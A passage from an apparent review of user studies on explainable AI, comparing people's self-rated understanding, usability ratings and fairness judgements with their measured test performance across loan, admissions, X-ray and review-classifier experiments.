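Recent experiments that add explanations find small gains. In the car-price experiment by Matschak and colleagues, explanations had a weak effect on perceived transparency. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) measured the closely related feeling of understanding. Its 128 participants rated charts that explain an AI system's outputs, half the time with an added explanation written by a language model. The added explanation raised perceived understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 out of 5, or about a third of a standard deviation. Because everyone had the charts, this gain reflects only the effect of adding text to an existing explanation.

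The best test of whether transparency ratings track disclosure would be to give people false explanations, which disclose nothing true and so shouldn't raise the ratings. But the experiments that gave people empty or invented reasons, such as those with the diet app and stroke-risk predictions, mainly studied trust and reliance. Springer and Whittaker cite earlier work in which animations that only simulated transparency made people overconfident in a system even when it made mistakes, and in which people were more satisfied with a news feed when they had controls that did nothing. Schrills and colleagues warn that explanations with no diagnostic content can make people overestimate their understanding, and suggest comparing SIPA scores with people's performance. Transparency ratings are probably affected too, but none of these findings comes from measuring them directly.

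No pooled estimate seems to exist for perceived transparency like Atf and Lewis's for trust or Haag's for accuracy. Mangold and colleagues conclude that user studies often don't evaluate the parts of a system meant to make it transparent, and that the field lacks validated questionnaires. An experiment to fill the gap could split a bank's loan officers into four groups that receive a true and complete list of reasons, a true list with the main reason missing, a false list, or no list. If the first three groups rated the system as equally transparent, the bank couldn't use the ratings to judge whether its explanations are honest.

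## Do explanations help people understand a system, or only make them feel that they do?

Explanations usually make people feel that they understand a system better, but improve their scores on tests of understanding much less consistently. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) came to this conclusion in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* after reviewing 97 papers with user studies. They classified 22 of the papers as measuring how well people said they understood a system, and 25 as testing how well people actually understood it. Only nine did both, so most of the researchers could not have noticed a difference between the two.

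### Ways to test understanding

Before a forward-simulation test, people study examples of the system's decisions, with or without explanations. A loan officer, for example, might study 20 applications and the system's decision on each, then predict its decisions on new ones. The experimenter scores her predictions against the system's decisions, even when those are wrong, so if the system would wrongly refuse a reliable applicant, the correct answer is "refuse".

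This test is easy to get wrong, because people can score well without understanding the system. Explanations left on the screen can reveal the answer. If the system is nearly always right, an officer can score well by judging the applicants herself, so the test needs some cases that the system gets wrong. If the system approves 16 of the 20 new applications, someone who answers "approve" every time scores 80%.

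Suppose 100 officers take a test with 20 new applications, of which the system approves ten and refuses ten. Someone who guesses gets ten right on average. Half the officers studied the earlier cases with explanations and half without:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions out of 20 (chance level 10) | 14 | 12 |
| "I understand how the system works" (1–7) | 4.4 | 5.4 |

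Both groups learned something. One officer's 14 could be luck, since about 6% of people who guessed would get 14 or more right, but 50 people guessing would almost never average 12. The officers with explanations predicted the system less well but felt that they understood it better. This could happen if occupation had the longest bar in most of the charts they saw, and they concluded that it decided everything. Officers without charts had to compare the cases themselves, and may have noticed that recent credit inquiries could outweigh occupation. A researcher who collected only the ratings would report that explanations had improved understanding by one point.

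In counterfactual simulation, the experimenter shows people a case and its outcome, changes something about the case, and asks what the system would do now. For example, a loan officer might learn that the system refused an applicant with six recent credit inquiries, then have to say whether it would have refused her with two. Refused applicants want to know something similar.

Other questions test whether people know which features matter and in which direction. People can answer some of these from prior beliefs, because almost anyone would guess that good grades help someone get into university. In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) hid the names of some features so that people could answer only from what they had learned about the algorithm. For instance, they asked how an applicant's chances would change if "Unnamed Attribute 1" rose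 from 40 to 70.

People can also try to predict a system's failures, which is harder because they have to know both what the system will do and what it should do. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, used a program that classifies restaurant reviews by adding up scores for single words. It classed "Wasn't good..." as positive. Someone who realizes that the program handles negation badly can predict similar mistakes.

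### An admissions algorithm with its workings on show

Cheng and colleagues ran their experiment online in August 2018 with 199 people in the United States. The algorithm sorted applicants for a master's programme into four categories, from strong reject to strong accept, by adding up weighted scores for 15 attributes. The control group saw only a list of the attributes. The other participants each used one of four interfaces. Two showed the algorithm's workings, with a bar chart of how the weighted attributes added up to the decision, and two showed only applicants and decisions. In each pair, one interface let people change an applicant's attributes and see the effect, and the other let them browse a fixed set of applicants.

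Everyone then answered 12 questions, for a bonus of up to $3. Three were about unnamed attributes, four asked which change would help an applicant more, and five were forward simulation. The averages below come from the researchers' statistical model:

| Version | Correct answers out of 12 | Self-rated understanding (1–7) | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of attributes only | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
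| Fixed applicants, workings hidden | 5.2 | 5.0 | 5.9 |
| Fixed applicants, workings shown | 6.0 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| Interactive, workings hidden | 6.9 | 5.3 | 10.0 |
| Interactive, workings shown | 7.5 | 5.4 | 11.9 |

Interactive versions raised both test scores and self-rated understanding. Showing the workings added about one correct answer but raised self-rated understanding by only 0.18 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Cheng and colleagues write that all four interfaces beat the control, but in their results table the gain for the interface with fixed applicants and hidden workings was not significant.

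*Better Together?* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024) cites this experiment as evidence that showing a system's workings may reduce perceived understanding. This overstates the result, because ratings of understanding were slightly higher when the workings were shown. With the best interface, test scores rose by about 1.5 standard deviations and ratings by about 0.6, so the ratings were less sensitive than the test but moved in the same direction. The paper also mentions a later experiment in finance that used similar explanations and found the opposite pattern, so the gap between ratings and test scores may depend on the subject area.

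Cheng and colleagues suggest that the bar chart made people aware of how complicated the algorithm was, or that the extra mental effort lowered their confidence. In either case, someone who has just learned that a decision depends on 15 weighted attributes may justifiably feel less confident than someone who hasn't.

People with a bachelor's degree got about one more question right than others but did not rate their understanding higher. Ratings were higher among people who were more familiar with technology, although they did no better on the test. In a small experiment, one group may therefore give higher ratings just because it happens to include more people who are familiar with technology.

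The best group got only 7.5 of 12 questions right, after about 12 minutes with an algorithm far simpler than most current AI systems. If all the questions about helpful changes had two options, like the example in the paper, guessing would give between four and five correct answers, and the control group would have done little better than chance. None of the interfaces changed how much people trusted the algorithm, although some clearly helped them understand it.

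### Confidence before and after a test

Many people think they know how a bicycle or a rainbow works until someone asks them to explain it. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. One cause is that people who can name the parts of something often assume they know how the parts work together.

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the same illusion in people who read explanations from an AI system. Participants played private lenders on a website where people ask for loans. They saw 16 requests, each with a predicted risk of default. Coloured cells, based on Shapley values, showed how each feature raised or lowered the risk from an average of 32%. For example, having three or more dependents lowered one applicant's predicted risk by seven percentage points. Participants could also load more requests or invent an applicant and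 see the prediction.

Participants rated their understanding several times on a scale with unusually concrete labels. A 1 meant they could name the features the system used, a 4 meant they understood the features' relative importance, and a 7 meant they also understood how feature values might interact. The researchers supervised 40 participants by video, and another 107 took part online without supervision.

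| When people rated their understanding | Online (107 people) | Supervised (40 people) |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | 4.33 | Not asked |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| After writing down how the system worked | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| After taking a test | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

The online group's final ratings were lower than those it gave before seeing any explanations. Writing an account of the system lowered ratings significantly only in the supervised group, whose members spent about 11 minutes on it, compared with seven in the online group. Taking the test did not lower ratings in either group. People seem not to have noticed how badly they were doing until they saw their marks.

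The test had eight questions. In six, people chose which of five ranges the predicted risk would fall in, and in the other two they chose which of three applicants had the highest or lowest risk. Guessing would give about 1.9 correct answers on average (6 × 1/5 + 2 × 1/3). The online group averaged 2.7 and the supervised group 2.9, so after studying the explanations, people answered about one more question correctly than they would have by guessing.

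This marking was rather harsh, since a person who chose 41–60% when the system predicted 68% got no credit. The supervised group's answers were about 1.1 ranges off on average, while random answers to the six range questions would be about 1.7 off. People may therefore have known somewhat more than their marks showed, and being told they had matched the AI on only three of eight requests may have discouraged them too much.

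A more serious limitation is that everyone studied the explanations before the test, so the experiment can't show whether explanations raised or lowered scores. It does show that people who have read explanations overrate their understanding. But if everyone overrates it by about a point, ratings could still correctly show which of two explanations is better. To find out whether they do, researchers have to compare ratings and scores across different explanations.

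The kind of explanation probably contributed to the overconfidence. A Shapley value is one number for one feature of one case, and it can hide how the feature's effect depends on other features. Having three dependents might lower the risk for one applicant and hardly matter for the next. A lender who has seen a few shaded rows can easily infer from them a general rule that the system doesn't follow. Warren and colleagues found a similar illusion in 2023 with a system that predicts whether people are over the legal alcohol limit for driving.

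### Predicting a model without catching its mistakes

People can also understand a model well enough to predict its output better without getting better at catching its mistakes. In house-price experiments published in 2021, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues gave participants models that made the same predictions but appeared to use either few or many features, with their workings either visible or hidden. Participants who saw the workings of a model with few features were better at predicting its output. But seeing a model's workings did not help people catch its large mistakes, and if anything made them worse at catching them.

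An officer with the full points table can work out every applicant's score exactly. But to notice that a score is absurd, she has to stop adding up points and consider what is unusual about the applicant. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra information distracted people from doing this. Their result means that someone who scores high in forward simulation may still be unable to supervise a system.

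In 2020, Hase and Bansal used forward and counterfactual simulation to compare several explanation methods on text and tables of data. Few clearly helped. LIME improved people's predictions for tables, and explanations based on typical past cases helped in counterfactual simulation. Because a method can help with one kind of data or question and not another, a single experiment can't show which method is best for understanding in general.

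Hase and Bansal also asked people to rate whether each explanation showed them why the system "thought what it did". Schuff and colleagues point out that these ratings did not predict whether people's answers were correct, so a developer who chose a method by these ratings would have been no more likely to pick one that worked.

### Reading too much into an explanation

Standard tests mostly check whether people have learned what an explanation contains. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, also tested whether people realised what the explanation left out. For example, a counterfactual explanation might tell a rejected loan applicant that she would have been approved with £5,000 less debt. She might conclude that debt was the most important factor, but the explanation doesn't show how important each factor was.

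In their online study, 200 people judged statements about four kinds of explanation: feature importance, a counterfactual, a description of the model's structure, and a picture of the boundary between the model's possible decisions. For each explanation, one statement was about something it conveyed and another was about something it did not. The researchers used two simple models, a decision tree and logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability), so the explanations were accurate and any false conclusion came from the reader.

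People recognised what an explanation conveyed more easily than what it left out. They understood feature importance and the boundary picture better than counterfactuals and model structure, but they also drew more unfounded conclusions from the first two. People may see little reason to ask what is missing when an explanation is easy to read.

People who correctly understood what an explanation conveyed were more confident than those who misunderstood it, so confidence was a useful guide to this kind of understanding. But people who wrongly read into the explanation something it left out were more confident than those who recognised its limits. A rating of overall understanding combines these two kinds of confidence, so it may be high for someone who has read a chart correctly and then drawn false conclusions from it.

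In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), people also rated counterfactuals as less understandable, but they made more accurate decisions with them. The 288 participants each decided on eight loan requests. Some had no AI advice, some saw advice without an explanation, and the rest saw advice with past cases, feature attributions, rules or counterfactuals. When the system was right, participants who saw counterfactuals also followed its advice more often and reported less mental effort.

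That is another reason not to choose explanations by how understandable people say they are. But accurate decisions don't show that people understood the system, because someone can follow good advice without knowing how the system produced it. The benefit may also be specific to this task, since Haag's pooled estimate for counterfactuals was close to zero.

### Understanding more than the output

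Forward simulation is a narrow test of understanding for someone who has to decide whether a system should exist. Schmude and colleagues interviewed 43 people about an algorithm built for Austria's public employment agency to predict job-seekers' chances of finding work. The agency never used it. Participants could choose from 36 short question-and-answer explanations of the system's data, technical details, use and social context. They completed four tasks and decided whether the agency should deploy the system.

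Twelve people did this alone, and the others worked in eight groups of three to five. Those working alone studied the explanations in more depth and did better on the tasks, but they missed having someone to discuss the system with. Groups used the explanations to reach a shared understanding and to find arguments for and against deploying the system. With so few people and groups, the difference in task performance is only suggestive.

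Schmude and colleagues count explaining, interpreting and applying information, and taking another person's perspective, as parts of understanding. A job-seeker might be unable to predict anyone's score but know that the system used nationality, that counsellors could overrule it, and that they had to give a reason when they did. She would fail a forward-simulation test but have a good basis for an opinion on whether the system should be deployed. Interviews can bring out this kind of knowledge, which a simulation score or a single rating would miss, but they are slow to run and hard to compare across studies.

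### Two newer questionnaires

Ratings and test scores may disagree only because they measure different things. "I understand the system" could mean that someone knows what the system is for, while the test measures how well they can predict its output. Schuff and colleagues avoid this problem with a questionnaire about how well people feel able to predict a system. They started with 60 statements and kept six, which people rate from 1 to 7. One is "I can tell which responses the system will likely give", and another is about whether people have seen enough responses to make predictions.

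The first test used an imaginary classifier that sorted coloured shapes into class A or class B. Two hundred people each saw one of five versions, which differed in how many examples they showed and how consistent the classifier was. Which version people saw accounted for about a quarter of the variation in their ratings. So people can sense how predictable a system is, at least when they know nothing about the subject and have only the examples to judge by.

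They did much worse with the program that judged restaurant reviews. Another 200 people, in eight groups of 25, saw 20 reviews with the program's verdicts, half of which were wrong, and then predicted its verdicts on new sentences. Six groups saw the same program with either no explanation, a heat map over the words or a bar chart, and three of these groups could also type in their own sentences. The other two groups had no explanations and saw versions of the program with random noise added to the word scores.

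People who saw heat maps rated the program as more predictable than those who saw bar charts of the same information, but the format made no significant difference to how well they predicted it. Noise made people's predictions clearly worse but did not significantly lower their ratings, although with groups of 25 the experiment could have missed a moderate drop.

Across all 200 people, ratings and correct predictions had a correlation of only 0.05. Schuff and colleagues nevertheless conclude that ratings predict correctness, based on a statistical model that also included trust, time spent and other measures. In that model, people who found the program more predictable did somewhat better, and people who trusted it more did worse. The ratings may therefore contain some information about what people know, but a researcher who looks at the ratings alone won't find it.

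The researchers suspect that participants relied on their own sense of whether a review was positive. Because people already know what "I like it!" means, the program's behaviour may have seemed obvious even when it was partly random. People have no such intuitions about which class an orange triangle belongs to. If this is right, people are especially likely to overrate their understanding of systems that do tasks they can do themselves, such as judging a tweet or a CV.

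The questionnaire is useful alongside forward simulation because both concern people's ability to predict the system. If people feel able to predict it but can't, they are overconfident and haven't just interpreted "understand" differently. Used alone, the questionnaire adds little to the SIPA scale, with which it shares about 73% of its variation. One of its six statements, "I can tell the reasons for the system's decisions", is also closer to perceived transparency.

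An explanation is little help to people who don't understand the inputs it mentions. For example, an applicant who is refused a loan because of "low character" needs to know what the lender means by character. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025) presents a questionnaire that measures how well people think they understand a single input to a system. In the study, 1,440 people each rated three of nine inputs, including credit score, total cholesterol and a job candidate's personality score.

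There are eight statements for numerical features and nine for categorical ones. Most are about what the feature represents and how it was measured, such as whether people can easily tell if a value is high or low. The last three cover opinions about the system's design: whether the feature should be used to predict the outcome, whether it is important and whether its influence is fair. An applicant may know exactly what "occupation" means on a credit form and still think the form shouldn't include it.

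During development, a focus group participant suggested asking whether a feature was a fair measure and might introduce bias. The researchers rejected the idea as unrelated to understanding, so it is surprising that the final version includes a fairness statement. They also considered statements about knowing how a change in the feature would change the outcome. These came closest to counterfactual simulation, but none is in the final questionnaire. Two factors fit the answers much better than one, which is a good reason to report the three opinions separately.

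Rossberg and colleagues did not compare the ratings with a knowledge test. Someone who mistakenly thinks a high credit score means a lot of debt could give the top rating to every statement about understanding. The questionnaire is still useful for preparing an experiment. If officers fail a forward-simulation test and also say they don't know what one of the features means, the researcher can define that feature before concluding that the explanation failed.

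### When to use ratings and when to use tests

People seem to judge their understanding partly by how easily they can follow an explanation and how familiar the subject is, but both are weak evidence of whether they could predict the system. This would explain why heat maps raised people's ratings of their understanding without improving their predictions, and why showing people how the admissions algorithm worked improved their scores without much effect on their ratings. It also fits the results for Cramer's art recommender, where ratings of understanding had almost no correlation with how accurately people described the system.

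Letting people check their predictions should bring their ratings of their own understanding closer to their test scores, and the interactive admissions interfaces raised both. But the opportunity to check isn't enough on its own. Most of Chromik's participants lowered their ratings after seeing their test results, even though they had been able to invent applicants and see the system's predictions. The online participants had spent less than four minutes exploring the explanations. In Schuff's experiment, about a fifth of the participants who could enter their own sentences never did.

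Researchers who claim that an explanation helps people understand a system should therefore report test scores as their main result. They should also report the chance level and the scores of a comparable group that didn't get the explanation, because a score of 60% is hard to interpret without them. Self-ratings are the right measure for claims about how people feel, such as that refused applicants feel better informed. Researchers with time for both measures could ask people to rate their understanding before the test and again after seeing their results. A large drop in the ratings would suggest that the explanation had made people overconfident.

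The test should also match what people need to do. Counterfactual simulation suits a refused applicant who wants to know what to change. A loan officer has to catch the system's mistakes, so a better test there is predicting when the system will fail. For a lender trying to meet the European court's standard, the closest test would be to ask customers which of their personal data the system used and how it used them.

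## Do explanations make a system easier to use?

Explanations can make a task quicker and less tiring when they point to the part of a case that matters, but they can also clutter the screen and waste users' time. Few experiments measure either effect. Haque and colleagues classified only three of the 58 studies they reviewed under usability. Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) reviewed 82 user studies in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* and noted that most papers still focus on understanding, trust and performance.

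Several of the usability claims in Haque's review are design advice that isn't based on measured effects. The reviewers write that developers should build accessible, interactive interfaces for non-technical users, and that involving stakeholders in development may improve usability. They also suggest that a particular explanation style could help users in finance and human resources, a point they repeat under fairness. They claim that feedback features make self-driving cars more usable, but the survey they cite was about navigation systems and tested no cars.

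### An easy explanation in a difficult system

Usability combines effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction, and an explanation can improve one of these while worsening another. For example, a chart that helps a loan officer catch more errors but takes 30 seconds to read makes her more effective but less efficient. In Haag's meta-analysis, explanations had a small average effect on correct decisions, so the open questions are mostly about effort, time and satisfaction.

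An explanation can also be easy or hard to use, separately from the rest of the system. The officer may find a chart clear but resent having to close it before she can open the next file. Or she may like everything about the system except a chart she can't read. A researcher who asks only about the system, or only about the explanation, will miss one of these problems.

### Four questionnaires

The System Usability Scale (SUS), which John Brooke published in 1996, is the most familiar measure for whole systems. It has ten statements, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The odd-numbered statements are positive and earn the rating minus 1. The even-numbered ones are negative and earn 5 minus the rating. Each statement therefore earns 0 to 4 points, and multiplying the total by 2.5 gives a score from 0 to 100. An invented loan officer might answer like this:

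| Statement (shortened) | Rating | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Would like to use it often | 4 | 3 |
| 2. Unnecessarily complex | 3 | 2 |
| 3. Easy to use | 4 | 3 |
| 4. Would need technical support | 1 | 4 |
| 5. Functions fit together well | 4 | 3 |
| 6. Too inconsistent | 2 | 3 |
| 7. Most people would learn it quickly | 4 | 3 |
| 8. Cumbersome | 3 | 2 |
| 9. Felt confident using it | 4 | 3 |
| 10. Had to learn a lot first | 2 | 3 |
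| Total | | 29 |

Her score is 29 × 2.5 = 72.5, which is only slightly above the average of about 68 for published evaluations. The score isn't a percentage.

None of the ten statements mentions explanations. If a new chart makes the system seem more complex to her (statement 2 goes from 3 to 4) but makes her more confident (statement 9 goes from 4 to 5), the 2.5-point loss and 2.5-point gain cancel out, and her total score stays the same. Her extra confidence would count as better usability even if the chart was misleading.

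The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) measures workload. After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, how well they think they did, how hard they worked, and how frustrated they felt, each on a scale from 0 to 100. In the original version, they also compare the six factors in pairs, choosing the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload, and the researcher weights the ratings accordingly. Many researchers skip this step and take a plain average. With a plain average, an explanation that raises mental demand by 12 points and changes nothing else raises the overall score by only 2, so the separate ratings are worth reporting.

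A workload score also can't distinguish useful effort from wasted effort. An officer who works hard to check a doubtful recommendation may give the same ratings as one who struggles to read a badly drawn chart, and an officer who ignores the explanation may report a lower workload than either.

In the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, by Hoffman and colleagues, people rate the explanation itself. They score eight statements from 1 to 5, including whether the explanation is detailed enough, complete and useful for their goals. The researchers also wrote a similar seven-item checklist for an independent expert to answer with yes or no. Comparing the two is useful because users may call an explanation complete when they don't know what it omits. People in a control condition without explanations can't fill in the scale, so it suits comparisons between explanations better than tests of whether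 to provide one.

### Rating a whole conversation

People often want to ask more than one question. Wijekoon, Wiratunga and colleagues (2024), in *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality*, give the example of a rejected credit applicant who asks why, then what else would help next time, then how the lender calculated her risk marker. Their XAI Experience Quality (XEQ) scale measures the quality of the whole exchange. It has 18 statements in four dimensions:

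- Learning is how far the experience builds knowledge or competence.
- Utility is how far it helps people complete their task.
- Fulfilment is how far it achieves what the explanations were for.
- Engagement is the quality of the interaction between the user and the system.

The researchers started with 40 statements, most of them from existing questionnaires, and edited them down to 32. Thirteen XAI experts then rated how relevant each one was, and 18 remained. The experts agreed unanimously on only four of these.

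In the main test, 238 people played either a student using a course-recommendation chatbot or someone applying for welfare. Each watched either a good version of the exchange or a deliberately poor one, whose explanations were less varied and didn't match what the user wanted to know. Total scores averaged 71 out of 90 for the good versions and 58 for the poor ones, or about 3.9 and 3.2 per statement.

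The paper reports this difference as 1.76 standard deviations, but the p-value of its t-test implies only about 0.8. The smaller figure fits better with another result. Software trained to guess from people's answers which version they had seen was right 63% of the time, where random guessing would be right 50% of the time. A difference of 1.76 standard deviations should have allowed about 80%. The scale can still distinguish good exchanges from poor ones on average, but not very reliably from one person's answers.

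The evidence for four separate dimensions is weaker. Answers to the 18 statements were highly consistent with one another (alpha of 0.96), and an exploratory analysis suggested a single overall factor. Wijekoon and colleagues report that every statement was strongly related to its assigned dimension, but they don't report how well a four-factor model fits compared with a one-factor model. A developer therefore has limited grounds for concluding that a system is good on learning but bad on utility. Scores were fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.76 among 35 people who repeated the test four weeks later.

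The participants had also watched a video instead of doing a task, yet one of the statements they rated was that the experience helped them complete their task. The researchers did not compare the XEQ with older questionnaires because they knew of none that measured the same thing. Without such a comparison, it isn't clear how much the XEQ adds to a satisfaction score, particularly as some of its statements are about trust and understanding.

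### Less effort with an X-ray

In *Impact of Explainable AI on Cognitive Load*, Herm (2023) found 17 publications relevant to explanations and mental effort, but only five had tested the connection. Herm's experiment used chest X-rays and an AI system that detected COVID-19. Each of the 246 medical students in the analysis judged one X-ray without an explanation and one with each of five kinds of explanation. After each X-ray, they rated their mental effort from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high).

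| Explanation | Median effort (1–7) | Correct answers | Average seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 49% | 73 |
| How the model works in general | 5 | 55% | 52 |
| Counterfactual | 5 | 65% | 50 |
| Similar cases | 4 | 68% | 60 |
| Why the system didn't give the other answer | 3 | 81% | 39 |
| Which part of the image mattered | 2 | 87% | 35 |

Every kind of explanation reduced effort, and the two best roughly halved the time students took. Less effort did not always mean less time, as students found explanations based on similar cases less demanding than counterfactual ones but took ten seconds longer over them.

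The explanations alone probably don't account for such large gains over no explanation. Students who got no explanation did no better than a coin toss, although the system was correct on 96% of the images in its own test. The paper doesn't make clear whether these students saw the system's answer. If they didn't, the experiment compared explained advice with no advice, and much of the benefit may have come from the advice itself.

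The ranking of the explanations is also less reliable than the sample size suggests. Each kind of explanation came with only two X-rays, one healthy and one infected, and each student saw one of the two. A doctor checked that the tasks were equally difficult, but with so few images, an unusually clear X-ray could have made one explanation look good.

Herm reports a correlation of −0.86 between effort and correct answers. The calculation appears to use only seven data points, the share of correct answers at each level of effort, so it doesn't show how closely effort and accuracy were related for individual students. Students who reported extremely low effort were less accurate than this trend would predict. Herm suggests that people become careless when a task demands too little of them.

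The experiment did not test whether students noticed wrong advice, and Herm warns that the quick, easy answers could be a sign of overreliance. A student who looks at the outlined area, sees something grey and agrees with the system would report little effort, answer quickly and, if the system is nearly always right, score well.

Later studies partly support this. In the 2025 experiment on sleep recordings, people found the transparent version of the software more useful and easier to check. But in Cau and Spano's 2025 loan experiment, counterfactuals reduced mental effort when the system was right, whereas they were among the most demanding explanations for the X-rays. An applicant with £5,000 less debt may be easier to imagine than a lung with a different shadow, so the easiest kind of explanation may depend on the task.

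### What users say they want

Oh and colleagues (2018) studied users' satisfaction with DuetDraw, a program in which a person and an AI system draw a picture together. Thirty people used it while thinking aloud, then answered survey questions and gave interviews. They were significantly more satisfied when the program gave detailed instructions. They always wanted to lead, and they wanted the AI to explain its intentions only when they chose.

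Participants rated the AI fairly low for predictability, controllability and comprehensibility but enjoyed drawing with it anyway. A good satisfaction score therefore doesn't show that people found a system easy to follow, at least when the task is fun and mistakes have no consequences. The benefit came from instructions, which tell people how to proceed, so participants might not have been as pleased with an explanation of why the program had drawn a tree.

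A later review, *A Systematic Review of Human-AI Co-Creativity* (2025), found comments on instructions and guidance in about 30% of the papers it covered. People again appreciated detailed instructions, which could be as simple as an example of how to use a feature. Poor signals caused problems in some studies, where an AI partner's lights changed from blue to red when it stopped following the user and began to lead. Users missed the change or thought it showed the partner's mood, and they disliked the partner because it seemed to ignore them at random. These observations come from many different projects, so they can't be used to estimate how often explanations fail in these ways.

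Chazette and Schneider (2020), in *Explainability as a non-functional requirement*, asked 107 people in Brazil and Germany to imagine that a navigation system had suggested a different route from their usual one. Some people answered for both a phone and a car's built-in system, which gave 127 answers. In 72% of these, people were interested or extremely interested in an explanation. This was the case for 19 of the 20 answers about built-in systems and 67% of those about phones.

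Respondents also listed up to three advantages and three disadvantages of explanations in general. Chazette and Schneider classed about 32% of the 231 comments on advantages as being about usability. Some of these said that explanations make a system easier to operate or teach people its features. About 28% of the 177 comments on disadvantages were also about usability, including complaints about cluttered screens and interrupted work. Twelve comments mentioned saving time and 16 mentioned losing it.

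The most common complaint, with 48 comments, was that explanations would contain unnecessary information. Another 35 comments called explanations annoying, tiring or something similar. The survey asked for both advantages and disadvantages, so the similar totals for each don't mean that they balance out. The respondents saw no explanations, so their comments are expectations, mostly from people who were good with software.

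### Detail, effort and explanations on request

More detailed explanations generally take longer to use. In Cheng's admissions experiment, the interface that people learned the most from also took them more than twice as long as a plain list of attributes. The extra time is worthwhile for someone who wants to understand an algorithm once, but not for someone who has to review 60 files by the evening.

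But the effort an explanation takes depends on more than its level of detail. In Herm's experiment, the general account of the model was meant to convey the most information, and it took as much effort to use as any other explanation and helped least. Much of it was irrelevant to the patient, so a longer explanation that stuck to the patient's X-ray might have been easier to use. Practice may matter too, since Herm suggests that regular users might come to prefer the fuller explanations.

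Giving explanations on request could help, because only users who want the detail spend time on it. In Chazette and Schneider's survey, 66% wanted explanations only on request, 28% only when something exceptional happened, and 4% in both situations. Haque and colleagues, however, list this survey in their table as one where explanations come with the recommendation. Asking for explanations is difficult for drivers, who most wanted them but can't safely tap on a screen to get them.

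A greater difficulty is that people may not ask for an explanation when they need one. Some users of Cramer's art recommender never clicked its "why?" link. People who are mistaken about how a system works, as some of Springer and Whittaker's participants were, have no reason to ask for a correction. Explaining in stages has the same weakness unless the first stage corrects such mistakes.

Buçinca and colleagues published a more direct test in 2021, an experiment with 199 people. They tried three designs meant to make people think before accepting an AI system's advice, including one that showed the advice only on request. Taken together, the three designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation in the ordinary way. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so a developer who chose by user ratings would have rejected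 the most effective ones.

Suppose an officer handles 60 files a day, the system is wrong about six of them, and each explanation takes 30 seconds to read. Reading them all takes half an hour. Reading ten takes five minutes, but if she picks them at random, on average only one will be for a file the system got wrong. Showing explanations on request saves time without missing many useful ones only if she tends to ask about the files where the system is wrong. The bank could check this by recording which explanations officers open. If officers mostly miss the files where the system is wrong, the bank could show explanations automatically when the system is unsure or disagrees with the officer's first judgement, and leave the rest on request.

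## Do explanations make decisions seem fairer, and do they help people notice unfair ones?

Explanations usually make people feel better informed about a decision, but they have a smaller and less consistent effect on whether people think it was fair. They can help people notice that a system openly uses gender or race, but they help much less when it discriminates through a less obvious factor. People who notice a bias don't always make fairer decisions themselves.

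### Four kinds of perceived fairness

A refused applicant who calls the decision unfair could mean several things. In 2001 Jason Colquitt, who studies fairness at work, published a questionnaire that separates four kinds of perceived fairness, and many researchers have since adapted it for decisions made by AI. These sample items are reworded for a loan:

| Kind | Sample item | What an explanation could change |
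|---|---|---|
| Distributive (the outcome) | The refusal was justified, given my finances | A little, if it shows whether she deserved the refusal |
| Procedural (the process) | The lender's procedures were free of bias | A lot, in either direction |
| Interpersonal (the treatment) | The lender treated me with respect | Mainly through its wording |
| Informational (the account given) | The lender explained its procedures thoroughly | A lot, since the item is about the explanation |

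Some researchers combine the last two as interactional fairness. A person can rate the same decision differently on each of the four kinds. For example, an applicant may get a polite, thorough letter that tells her the lender marked her down for her postcode. She may give the letter high ratings and the procedure a low one.

Psychologists have a theory of how the kinds of fairness are connected when people make decisions. It holds that a thorough explanation helps people judge whether the procedure was fair, and that people who think it was fair are more likely to accept the outcome. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the theory also holds for decisions made by computers.

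### Comparing styles of explanation

Binns and colleagues asked 325 people in the UK to read 12 invented cases about loans, promotions, car insurance and frozen bank accounts, all with a bad outcome for the person concerned. One group saw no explanations. Each of the other four groups saw one style of explanation throughout: feature attributions, counterfactuals, a similar past case, or statistics on how people of the same age, gender or income had fared. Participants then rated statements about the decision from 1 to 5.

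The style of explanation made little difference. It affected only ratings of whether loan decisions followed a fair process, where the effect was barely significant (p = 0.046), and ratings of whether the factors were appropriate. The reported tests seem to compare the four styles only with one another, so they don't show whether any of them made decisions seem fairer than giving no explanation.

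In a second experiment, 65 people read about someone who had been turned down by four lenders or insurers, each of which gave a different style of explanation. This time, style affected how people rated the process and the factors for both loans and insurance. For loans, it also affected whether they thought the outcome was deserved. Explanations that cited similar past cases got the lowest ratings, especially compared with counterfactuals.

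Interviews with another 19 people suggest why. One participant objected that Joel's poor performance didn't mean that Jing would perform badly too. Counterfactuals seemed fairer when they named something the applicant could realistically do. The same participant approved of a lender that refused a loan but told the applicant they would have been approved with a higher income or a smaller request.

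Binns and colleagues suspect that people who see one style repeatedly stop noticing it and focus on the cases. A refused applicant normally gets only one letter, so the first experiment is closer to her situation. A bank that shows testers four designs side by side may find clear preferences that would make no difference to its customers.

The ratings correlated roughly as the theory predicts. Ratings of the process correlated at 0.69 with ratings of whether the outcome was deserved, compared with 0.48 in a meta-analysis of decisions made by people. Understanding the process correlated at only 0.40 with thinking it fair, so many people could understand a decision and still object to it.

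### Giving people more information

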